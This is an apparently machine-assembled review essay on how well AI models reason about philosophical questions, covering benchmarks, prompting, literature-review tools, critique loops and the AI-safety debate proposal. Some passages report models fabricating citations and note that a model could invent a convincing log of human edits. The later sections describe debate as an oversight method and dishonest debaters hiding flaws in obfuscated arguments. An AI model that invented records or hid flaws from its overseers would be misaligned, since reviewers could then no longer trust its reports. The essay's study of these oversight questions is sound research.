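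General capability has also risen linearly over about the same period. The best score on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. These similar trends are only weak evidence that the two are connected, because any two abilities that developers are steadily improving will rise together. Checking whether the models that lead on other tests also lead on this one is more informative.

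Models that do better on general tests mostly do better on conceptual questions too, and newer and larger models generally have an advantage. The 2025 ranking put OpenAI's o3 above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro above OpenAI's o1, which is also their order on Epoch's general index. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, ranked above both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, although the differences were within the margin of error. In 2026, Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside tests, but not on the CRI. Fable 5's score includes Opus 5's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused.

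Exceptions like these are normal. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The CRI may follow general capability about as closely as other tests do, but Cooper and colleagues did not publish a correlation for it.

williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, describes current models' relative weakness in conceptual reasoning as "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities". If this means that conceptual scores are almost unrelated to general ones, the rankings count against it. But williawa is writing about how weak models are at conceptual reasoning compared with their other abilities. That gap could vary from model to model even if both abilities usually improve together.

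### Whether longer reasoning helps

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models on LMCA to test whether extended reasoning, or "thinking", improves a model's judgement. Each pair was either the same model with thinking switched on and off, or a model and a separate reasoning version of it, such as Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium.

| Model | Pairwise error without thinking | With thinking |
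|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

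Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was only about 0.001. The margins of error for the individual scores are around 0.02, larger than any of the differences, so the pattern could be mostly chance. (Both models in a pair rated the same critiques, so a direct analysis of the differences would have been more precise.)

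Cooper and colleagues ran these experiments with chain of thought, and in the Aunt Dahlia example Opus 4 worked through each rating in its visible answer. Switching thinking off apparently removed only an additional stage of reasoning, so the results don't show that the models judged just as well without any reasoning.

A 2026 comparison in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* comes closer to a direct test of models with and without reasoning. Two models rated critiques either immediately or after a chain of thought. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's error fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.0651 to 0.0501, and the error of the open model Qwen 3.6-27B fell by about 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

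The set-ups also differed in other ways. For the immediate ratings, the researchers switched off Opus 4.8's extended thinking, asked it for a number from 0 to 99, and averaged eight answers, but they averaged only three answers with reasoning. Since averaging reduces random error, this probably favoured the immediate ratings, and reasoning may have helped more than the researchers measured. For Qwen, they calculated the immediate rating from the probabilities it assigned to the digits 0 to 9. They called the evaluation small and gave no margins of error, so it isn't safe to conclude that stronger models gain more from reasoning.

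The two sets of results are compatible. Writing out some reasoning may help a model notice what a critic is claiming, while thinking for longer adds little. Reasoning may also have become more useful for conceptual questions since 2025. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same comparison on models from both years.

Some indirect evidence supports Cooper and colleagues' guess that thinking trained mostly on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to philosophy. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with and without thinking on RewardBench, a general test of judging answers that includes mathematics and code, and concluded that thinking helps. On LMCA, a Qwen 3 model of similar size did slightly worse with thinking. However, the models, prompts and measures differed between the two comparisons.

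The 2025 result could have other explanations. Perhaps the visible reasoning had already provided most of the benefit. A model might also use extra reasoning to defend its first impression, as Opus 4 may have done in the Aunt Dahlia case.

A good test would use three copies of one base model. Researchers would train the first to reason about mathematics and code, and the second to reason about conceptual arguments and judge them, with the same amount of training. They would then have each copy rate new critiques with no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning, keeping the prompt, rating scale and number of samples the same. If Cooper and colleagues are right, longer reasoning should help the second copy much more than the first. The third copy would be trained to judge conceptual arguments without being trained to reason, since practice at judging could improve the ratings by itself.

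*J1* used reinforcement learning to train models to reason before judging answers, including answers to prompts with no verifiable solution, and reported leading results on several judging benchmarks. This shows that developers can train reasoning directly on judgement, but not whether the benefit extends to philosophical arguments.

### Contested cases of causation

In LMCA, models rate other people's arguments. Philosophers have also tested whether models can answer a disputed question themselves. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) asked several chatbots to identify causes in a kind of puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis popularised.

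In these "neuron diagrams", each unit either fires or doesn't, and can stimulate or block others. In one well-known case, C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. A fires at the same time as C and would have made B fire, which would have made E fire, but C blocks B. Nearly everyone thinks C caused E and A did not. But a simple counterfactual test, on which C is a cause only if E would not have fired without it, gives the wrong answer here, because without C, B would have fired and made E fire anyway.

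Vervoort and Nikolaev described 25 diagrams in words and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the last unit in each fires and what causes it to fire or not. GPT-3.5 identified the causes correctly in one case. GPT-4, whose answers were collected in a single run, did so in 13 cases and was partly correct in two more. In February 2025 the researchers tested newer models, this time asking for short answers that gave only the earliest causes.

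| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

o3-mini did much worse than the older GPT-4, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that asking for short answers without reasoning steps may have caused this. All the models did worse on the most complex diagrams. The models are old and the test was small, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

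Some of the mistakes were failures to follow the description. In one diagram, E fires unless F does. GPT-4 correctly worked out that F didn't fire, but then concluded that E didn't fire for that reason. This error is unrelated to the philosophical difficulty of the case, which is that C both creates a threat to E and removes it. In a similar case, a falling boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking causes her to survive, but it seems odd to say that the boulder caused her survival.

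The test also needs an answer key for questions that philosophers dispute. Vervoort and Nikolaev used the verdicts that L. A. Paul and Ned Hall treat as intuitive in their book on causation, and their own judgement for diagrams the book doesn't cover. They argue that people's intuitions about most of these cases agree, even though nobody has found a definition of "cause" that fits them all. A correct answer is therefore mainly one that matches a common intuition. The model doesn't have to explain why that intuition is right, which is much of what philosophers argue about.

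To check the answers more systematically, the researchers developed their own definition of a cause. Roughly, something is a cause if the effect disappears when it is removed, with any backup route that was blocked in the actual case kept blocked. In the example, if they remove C and keep B silent, E doesn't fire, so C counts as a cause. If they remove A instead, C still makes E fire through D, so A doesn't count. They chose this definition partly because it fits the diagrams in the test, so it isn't an independent check on the answer key.

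Vervoort and Nikolaev regard this definition as their main theoretical result and as an example of how people and AI might do philosophy together. The chatbots' surprisingly good answers prompted them to look for it, but they say they found it themselves, through a somewhat tedious search for patterns across many diagrams.

### Abilities these tests leave out

Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to eventually drive a significant part of philosophical research. To do this, they would need several abilities that the CRI and the causation test don't measure.

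LMCA doesn't measure originality. Its raters don't mark down familiar objections, so these can score as highly as new ones. But a philosopher who only repeated well-known objections would contribute little to research.

The tests also don't measure how well a model chooses a problem, because they supply the position, the probability question or the diagram. Getting 98% on DTBench, for example, doesn't show that a model could invent Newcomb's problem. A researcher has to notice that a question is worth asking, that an accepted distinction is confused, or that two debates depend on the same assumption.

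The tests also involve little sustained argument. Some of LMCA's positions are long, but models only rate separate critiques of them. In a paper or book, the author has to keep terms consistent, answer objections without giving up the main claim, and revise earlier sections when a later argument fails. ACCoRD checks for one kind of inconsistency, but only between separate short answers.

Even for short texts, the index measures only how well a model judges arguments. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of how well it writes them. They also cite a 2026 risk report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. METR concluded that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, though anecdotal reports suggested that agents were exceptionally strong where they could easily check their progress and try many approaches.

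## Preparing the question, the sources and the prompts

When researchers test a model's conceptual reasoning, they give it a finished position, a fixed question and a rating scale. Someone who wants a model's help with their own philosophical question has to decide for themselves exactly what to ask, what to tell the model about the existing debate, and how many ideas to request. Few experiments have compared ways of making these choices for conceptual work, so people rely mostly on practitioners' advice and on evidence from related tasks.

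### Narrowing the question

Suppose a user asks a model to write something original about whether poverty makes people less free, but doesn't say what "free" means or which claim is in dispute. The model will probably survey the debate.

Cooper and colleagues had trouble with vague writing when they rated critiques for LMCA. If a critique points roughly towards an obvious good objection, a rater can easily read that objection into it. Sometimes a model seemed to make a correct point by accident, and its next few sentences showed that it hadn't understood the point. The researchers suggest using positions that call for more detailed critiques, because raters are unlikely to mistake a vague paragraph for a sophisticated argument.

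A narrow question should help for the same reason, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. The user could ask, "If only interference by other people can make someone unfree, does lack of money make people less free in a society that enforces private property?" The model then has to argue from a particular definition. It also helps to ask for a concrete case, since misunderstandings often show up there. A question is too broad if a draft could answer it without contradicting anyone, and too narrow if the answer follows from the definitions alone.

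Users who don't know how to narrow a question can ask a model for sub-questions. A participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried this in 2023 as part of an experiment in "cyborgism", using models to aid one's own thinking while delegating as little as possible to them. ChatGPT listed 10 or 100 questions raised by an essay, then broke them down further. Many of the questions would have been useful to a newcomer, but none was very surprising, and the participant had to discard a lot of them to keep the reading manageable.

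### Stating the position and the known replies

A model also needs information about what people have already said. Like LMCA's raters, it can't always identify which objections a position's author has considered and accepted, and without that information it will probably raise the best-known one.

The question about poverty shows how much difference the known replies make. On one view in LMCA, poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critic's objection relied on an intuition about two people without legs that not every rater found convincing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's reply doesn't need that intuition, because it accepts that only interference by others reduces freedom. If a woman who can't afford a train ticket tries to travel anyway, other people will stop her, which they wouldn't do if she had the money. Her poverty therefore exposes her to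 interference, so it makes her less free even on this view.

Defenders of the original position can respond in at least two ways. They can say that the rules of property, not the woman's poverty, cause the interference, or that keeping people away from what belongs to others doesn't reduce their freedom. Cohen objected that the second response would also mean a justly imprisoned criminal had lost no freedom. A model given this exchange can start from the unresolved part of the debate.

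However, a list of known replies may lead the model to produce small variations on them. It is easy to run the request both with and without the list and compare the results. This suggestion is not based on experimental findings.

RIET Lab designed a test that varies how much context a model gets when analyzing an argument from an article about ethics. The model has to work out the argument's conclusion from its premises, or its premises from its conclusion. It sees the relevant paragraph alone, the paragraph with the moral theory named, the paragraph with short definitions, or the whole article. Users could try the same four versions on a text they know well before deciding how much context to supply.

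Practitioners often advise giving a model everything a person would need to do the task. This is sensible, but more material doesn't always help. On some research questions, certain models did better with only instructions than with a full set of documents. Models also sometimes restated the right concepts but misused them. If a draft summarises Cohen accurately but argues as though he had rejected the definition, the model has the information and isn't using it, so adding another article is unlikely to help.

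With HAI Lab's tool *Writing Anima*, a user uploads an author's texts, and a model simulates that author and comments on the user's draft. This may be a quick way to find the author's likely replies, but the user still has to check that the real author would make them.

### Finding and checking the literature

A model that relies on memory may invent references. In the 2023 experiment, the models cited an author who apparently doesn't exist, although the views they attributed to people seemed reasonable. Checking that a reference is real is therefore a separate task from checking what the model says about it.

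Himmelreich and Meyer presented PhilLit, a tool for philosophical literature reviews, in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, published on the philosophy news site Daily Nous in February 2026. They say general-purpose research agents, including those of the leading AI companies, still fabricate citations and can't tell good philosophical research from other material. PhilLit runs on Claude. It takes a topic or question from the user and searches three philosophy sources (PhilPapers, the Stanford Encyclopedia and a book review journal from Notre Dame) and four broader academic databases, including OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

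PhilLit checks every bibliographic detail, such as author, journal, year and page range, against records in databases like these. It deletes any detail it can't confirm, so an entry may be incomplete but shouldn't contain false information. The user receives an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around the main debates and positions, and an annotated bibliography that they can import into a reference manager. For people who pay by use, a review costs $9 to $13 on average.

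These checks should prevent most invented references, but PhilLit can still misdescribe a real paper, miss an important one or misstate how two debates are related. Himmelreich and Meyer accept that a good review also has to be accurate in its interpretations, comprehensive and perceptive. When they published the post, they had not tested PhilLit against these standards and said they didn't know how well it meets them, but they were planning two studies. In one, philosophers would use PhilLit on topics they knew well and assess the results. In the other, philosophers would give feedback on reviews that other people had generated.

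Gallant Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, has a *literature review toolkit* whose scripts confirm that each DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, leads to the cited paper. If a check fails, the review stops until someone fixes the problem. But an AI agent writes the summary of each paper from its abstract, and the lab is clear that the scripts check only facts, not summaries. This limitation seems particularly serious in philosophy, where an abstract often gives the conclusion and only hints at the argument.

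The toolkit also requires every review to include a separate search for the older papers from which a debate developed. According to Gallant Lab's *Phases in detail*, the main search favours recent work and misses these papers. Without the separate search, a review on poverty and freedom might include recent discussions of Cohen but not Cohen's own work.

Claudistotle's *Philosophy Research, Automated* advertises a tool that takes a user from a rough idea to a finished paper with "zero hallucination". It describes checking citations against real databases, which is useful but doesn't justify such a broad promise. Himmelreich and Meyer want PhilLit's users to read the papers and form their own views, and don't want them to use it to write text for publication.

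It is unclear whether users will do that. In a comment on the post, a reader called Michel asked whether in a few years philosophers would still search in their old ways or just use the tool. Someone who stops reading widely will also find it harder to notice what a review has left out.

At a minimum, users can choose several cited papers and look for the passages that support the summaries. A common mistake is attributing to an author a view that the author describes only to reject it. Some practitioners have a model compare a draft with one source at a time instead of loading all the sources into one conversation. Neither method has experimental support in philosophy, but both make errors easier to trace.

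### Showing the model good work

A prompt can use examples as well as instructions to convey what the user wants. Cooper and colleagues used a prompt without examples for their 2025 rankings of models. It contained the position and the critique, a list of things to consider, an explanation of what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean, and a request to think step by step. They gave no figures for how much adding examples improved the models' performance.

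The LMCA team has also done extensive prompt optimisation (trying many versions of a prompt and keeping the ones that work best) to get models to rate critiques as the human experts do. When they released the dataset, they had only just started optimising prompts for writing critiques, and they described their prompts as half-baked. Rating is easier to optimise because the expert ratings provide a target. For writing, the team used LLM judges to speed up the work, so a prompt's scores could improve because of a judge's blind spots, without the critiques getting better. In either case, it is sensible to test the final prompt on examples that were not used to choose it.

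Evidence from other tasks suggests that changing the prompt brings modest gains. Giving small Qwen 3 models worked examples on RewardBench raised accuracy only slightly and used more than eight times the compute. Switching on extended thinking raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points with less than twice the compute. In tests of classifying arguments, rephrasing the prompt several ways and taking a vote among the model's answers typically improved results by a few points. These tasks have answer keys, and none requires an original argument.

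The choice of examples probably matters more than their number. Cooper and colleagues give their LLM judge rated objections that all address the same position as the objection it has to rate. These show the judge where that position is weak, which examples about unrelated topics could not do. A user who wants objections to a position could likewise include a good objection and a bad one in the prompt and explain the difference.

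The two Aunt Dahlia critiques make a good pair because they open with the same sentence but blame different premises for bringing in an "ought". A model can't tell them apart by their tone or opening words, so it has to follow the argument. A careless selection from LMCA could instead teach the model simply to write at length, because the dataset's long human-written critiques are almost always strong. If the model's drafts copy the examples' phrasing or structure but make no better arguments, the user should choose more varied examples or remove them.

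### Why the ideas resemble one another

A user who asks for one idea will usually get a typical one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, a large one that called time a river and a smaller one that called it a weaver. Across a much wider set of open-ended requests, individual models repeated themselves and different models gave very similar answers.

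Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to human feedback. People who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, so a model trained on their preferences learns to favour typical answers. To counter this, the researchers ask the model for several answers at once, with the probability of each. In creative writing, the results were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary prompt. Neither team studied philosophical arguments, but the most typical argument on a philosophical question is probably one that philosophers already know.

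Another option is to ask the same question many times. If a model produces a certain idea with probability p in each attempt, its chance of producing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an idea with a 2% chance each time, 50 attempts give a chance of about 64%, and 150 attempts about 95%. But if the chance is 0.01% each time, 50 attempts raise it to just 0.5%.

Repeated sampling therefore works well for ideas that are slightly unusual and badly for ones the model almost never produces. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found diminishing returns when they generated 4,000 ideas on each of several computer science topics. Only about 200 per topic weren't near-duplicates. Their model is now old, but the result shows why the number of drafts is a poor measure of the number of distinct ideas.

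Changing the prompt can make a model more likely to produce a rare idea. On the poverty question, a user could ask for replies that accept Cohen's definition, then for replies that reject it, and then for cases where a rich person is less free than a poor one. Using models from several companies may also add variety, though less than if the models were independent.

A more radical option is to use a base model, which hasn't had the training that turns a model into an assistant. In the 2023 experiment, the participant used one called code-davinci-002 to explore an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether an AI that didn't share human values could still be a good successor to humanity. The participant generated many short continuations because long ones tended to drift off task. One prompt described an imaginary panel of thinkers from different fields discussing the question.

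The participant found the base model more creative but harder to keep on topic. ChatGPT stayed on topic but was often bland, and it was hard to get useful criticism from it. The participant had to plan the argument with little help from either model. These are one person's impressions of models that are long out of date, and the comparison wasn't blind. To test whether base models still have an advantage, researchers could have experts blindly rate equal numbers of ideas from a current base model and the assistant made from it.

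### From a vague request to a usable brief

With these preparations, the request for "something original" about poverty and freedom could become the following brief.

> **Question.** Suppose that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. Does lack of money make people less free in a society that enforces private property? **The debate so far.** Cohen argues that it does, because people without money are stopped from using things that people with money may use. His opponents reply that (a) property rules, not poverty, cause the interference, or (b) enforcing property rights doesn't reduce freedom. Cohen answers (b) with the case of a justly imprisoned criminal. **Sources.** Use Cohen's paper and the two replies, all attached. When you attribute a claim to an author, quote the passage that supports it. **Task.** Suggest ten further replies to Cohen. For each, state which of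 his premises it denies, describe a case in which it gives a different answer from his, and give the best objection to it. If a reply is a version of (a) or (b), say so. Don't write an essay yet. **Examples.** The attached page has one strong reply and one weak reply to a different argument, with an explanation of why the weak one fails.

The user can run this several times, reword the task between runs, and put all the suggestions in one list. The format makes duplicates easier to spot. For example, a model might suggest that free trains would let the woman travel even though she has no more money than before, so poverty can't be what makes her unfree. This is a version of (a), though it sounds new, because making the trains free only changes the rules about who may board.

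A more promising suggestion might be that the woman lacks the railway's permission. A rich passenger is stopped in the same way if the railway refuses to carry them, and money is only the usual means of getting permission. Cohen could answer that anything that reliably prevents interference makes its owner freer, even if it sometimes fails. The user can now develop a specific disagreement about whether a usual means of avoiding interference counts as part of a person's freedom.

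Practitioners mostly advise that a person choose which idea to develop. A model asked to pick the best idea may pick the most familiar one, for the same reason that it suggested that idea so often. One or two ideas that seem odd are also worth keeping if they have a clear premise and a clear case, since those are easy to test in a short draft. If every idea on the shortlist denies the same premise, the user probably needs to change the prompt. Once the user has chosen an idea, they can ask for a full draft and have models criticise it.

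### Recording prompts and edits

A reader of the finished essay can't see any of this preparation. The paper *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, by Loi (2026), a philosopher at the University of Milan, proposes a way to document it. Loi argues that journals require authors to disclose their use of AI without explaining what the disclosure is for.

One could object that a sound argument is sound no matter how it was produced. Loi thinks this may be right, but that philosophers haven't settled the matter. If ethics discovers truths, as some believe, readers may need only the argument. Others believe that philosophy requires authors to engage with the question themselves, which readers can no longer infer from polished prose. Records would let both groups judge the work by their own standards. Loi accepts that simple arguments in applied ethics may not need records.

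Loi asks for five things:

- a short declaration of which models the author used and for what
- an index that links each part of the paper to the relevant records
- the author's own case that the records are adequate
- logs of each substantive revision, with the old text, the new text, the model used and the reason for the change
- the instructions that the author set before drafting, and notes on what later revisions taught them

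Readers should be able to use these to find out where human judgement made a difference, how the work developed, and whether the author understood and endorsed the result.

So far Loi has tried the scheme on only one paper, his own, and nobody else has assessed the result. The models drafted the logs under his direction, and he provides the original conversations only on request, so most readers will see a model's summary of what the models did. He also admits that he endorsed an interpretation of Sartre without the specialist knowledge to defend it against scholars, and that he produced more documentation than the scheme probably requires. He recognises that a model could invent a convincing history of human corrections, but replies that readers with different ideas of good authorship will look for different things, so one fabrication is unlikely to satisfy them all. That offers some protection,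 but a reader who sees only an invented log may have nothing to compare it with.

Authors also have reason to understate AI assistance, because disclosing it can damage a philosopher's reputation. Loi argues that the pressure to understate it is greatest for the most important work. An author can understate it without lying, for example by treating early conversations with a model as mere preparation because they later rewrote the text.

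Loi wants to show the author's part in the work and explicitly doesn't aim at reproducibility. People who want to learn which elicitation methods work need somewhat different information, such as the exact prompts, the model version and settings, the sources supplied, the rejected drafts and the human edits. The AI Philosophy Competition's methodology reports are another place to look for such details. The number of drafts is especially important, because an essay picked from 200 attempts looks just like one the model wrote on its first try.

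## Using models to criticise and revise drafts

After a model has written up the user's chosen idea, the user can have models find and fix faults in the draft. The draft might be an essay arguing that a woman without a train ticket is stopped because she lacks the railway's permission, not because she lacks money. Researchers have mostly tested critique and revision on code, logic puzzles and factual questions, where they can count the errors before and after. The case for using these methods in philosophy therefore depends heavily on extrapolating from easier tasks.

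### A basic loop

Several recent systems use parts of the following procedure.

1. Write a draft, with a short note of its question and scope.
2. Give both to several critics that can't see each other's work or the conversation behind the draft. Each critic must quote the passage it attacks.
3. Check each objection. Is the problem really there? Does the draft already deal with it elsewhere? Is it outside the draft's scope? Discard the objections that fail.
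4. Revise the draft to answer the remaining objections.
5. Compare the revision with the previous version and keep the better one.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a round produces no new objection that survives step 3, or until a fixed number of rounds is over.

The quotation rule, the three checks and the first stopping rule come from *Spark-to-Paper* (2026), which describes a system for writing research papers. One critic of the train essay might object that the railway could turn away a rich passenger too, but the essay already says so. Another might object that poverty damages people's health, which is true but outside the essay's scope. A third might give Cohen's likely answer about reliable protection from interference. That objection stands, so the author has to answer it or weaken the claim.

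Skipping step 3 can make a draft worse. An author who believed the mistaken critic in the Aunt Dahlia example would rewrite a harmless premise and leave the faulty one unchanged. Claude Opus 4 endorsed that critique when Cooper and colleagues tested it, so a model carrying out step 3 could have accepted it too. It is worth having a person check any objection that would change the main argument.

Systems differ in what the critic can see. In *CoWriter* (2026), the reviewing model reads the document and its goal but not the chat in which the user and the writing model produced it. It can look up sources to verify claims. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) can't see the sources, so it has to judge whether the draft makes sense as written. A philosophical essay probably needs both kinds of critic, since the first can catch a misreading of Cohen and the second a step that only someone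 who had just read Cohen would follow.

For step 5, *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence from open-ended writing. A model proposed revisions to its drafts, and an automatic verifier accepted or rejected each one. A critic model that played no part in these decisions preferred the accepted revisions to the drafts about 70% of the time, and the rejected ones about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The verifier was quite conservative. In the two settings tested, it rejected 132 and 143 revisions that the critic considered improvements, and accepted only 33 and 17 that the critic considered worse. All these preferences are a model's, and people might not share them.

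The stopping rule can also be a target score or a limit on the number of revisions. *Artificial Organisations* sends a draft back until the critic estimates that it has at least about an 85% chance of acceptance at a reputable journal, so the rule is only as good as the critic's estimate. *Writer-R1* (2026) allows at most four revisions. This limit is crude, but it stops a loop in which critics keep finding faults and the essay fills up with qualifications.

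### Self-critique and separate critics

The simplest way to get a draft criticised is to ask the model that wrote it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tested this on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning problems and word games. Models generally improved their answers by reviewing them, most consistently when the answers were easy to verify. The study also found cases of over-revision and did not cover long-form writing, so it provides little evidence that self-review improves essays.

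*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, describes circularity as the main problem with self-critique. A model that missed a mistake while writing may miss it again while reviewing. According to the survey, replacing the model's own critique with one from a separately trained critic improves reasoning, which suggests that feedback quality is the main bottleneck. A separate critic helps less if it shares the writer's blind spots, a problem that also limits panels of reviewers.

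Revising a draft seems to be easier for models than criticising it. *CoBG* (2026), which is about improving board game rulebooks, cites a 2024 finding that models have difficulty finding errors but repair them well once shown where they are. If this holds for philosophy, a user with limited time should spend it identifying the weak premise and let the model do the rewriting. However, some philosophical faults can't be repaired. If the objection about reliable protection from interference succeeds, the train essay may simply be wrong, and a model told to fix it will probably add a paragraph that hides the problem.

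### Debate

Debate is a more formal way to set models against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information.

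The paper's example question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to bring up the fact that most damages the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

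The researchers support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice has to give a separate count for each half of the range. Bob says which count is wrong, and they divide that half again. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

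Alice wins a debate if she can make a statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, at every turn, until the judge agrees with her. A fast judge who only reads a written proof can settle the questions in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle those in PSPACE, which includes NP and which most computer scientists think is much larger. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. In their one experiment, debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

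Philosophers already debate each other, and observers often can't tell who has won. Carlsmith quotes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, about his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the debate proposal. Yudkowsky considers both of them honest, but says that people had argued for ten years about which of them to believe without settling it. A debate between models would be faster and could follow stricter rules, but its judge would have the same difficulty telling who had won.

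### Experiments with critics, debates and panels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic (another copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with the solution. Both argued their case, and then the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check.

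The researchers scored the judge from 0 to 100 on how well it identified both correct and incorrect solutions (a measure called macro-F1). The table shows how much debate changed the score compared with consultancy.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
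| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes were not statistically significant, and the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions, and it barely changed how often they rejected correct ones.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

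The rebuttals made no measurable difference, which is the most useful result for someone revising an essay. One independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit of the full debate and took less computation. The researchers describe transfer to fuzzier work as a hypothesis. Their first condition may well hold in philosophy, since some models judge arguments much better than others. The second seems less likely to hold. A critic of a program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input. Some philosophical counterexamples can be checked in the same way, but many rely on an intuition that the judge may not share.

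Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The study analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

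Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single model argued for one of the statements, did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is real but modest. With two options, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so judges who started at 41.3% would have moved closer to 50% if they had changed their minds at random.

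Results for model judges were mixed. In one comparison, reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study, but no panel method significantly helped the models. When similar models discussed a question, models in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than models in an incorrect minority switched to the right one, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. The study tested judges rather than critics, but this result is a good reason to collect objections from different models separately before any of them sees the others'.

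Earlier debate experiments, which both papers review, succeeded more consistently when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Debate helps there partly by bringing evidence to the judge's attention. A philosophical essay usually puts the whole argument in front of the reader, so it is closer to the cases with weaker results. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four methods did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

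### Flaws that nobody can locate

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always tell which half of the range is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debaters often can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. In their experiments, people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated.

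They illustrate it with a very large number that mathematicians know isn't prime but can't factor. The dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one would be able to factor the number. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is unusually hard.)

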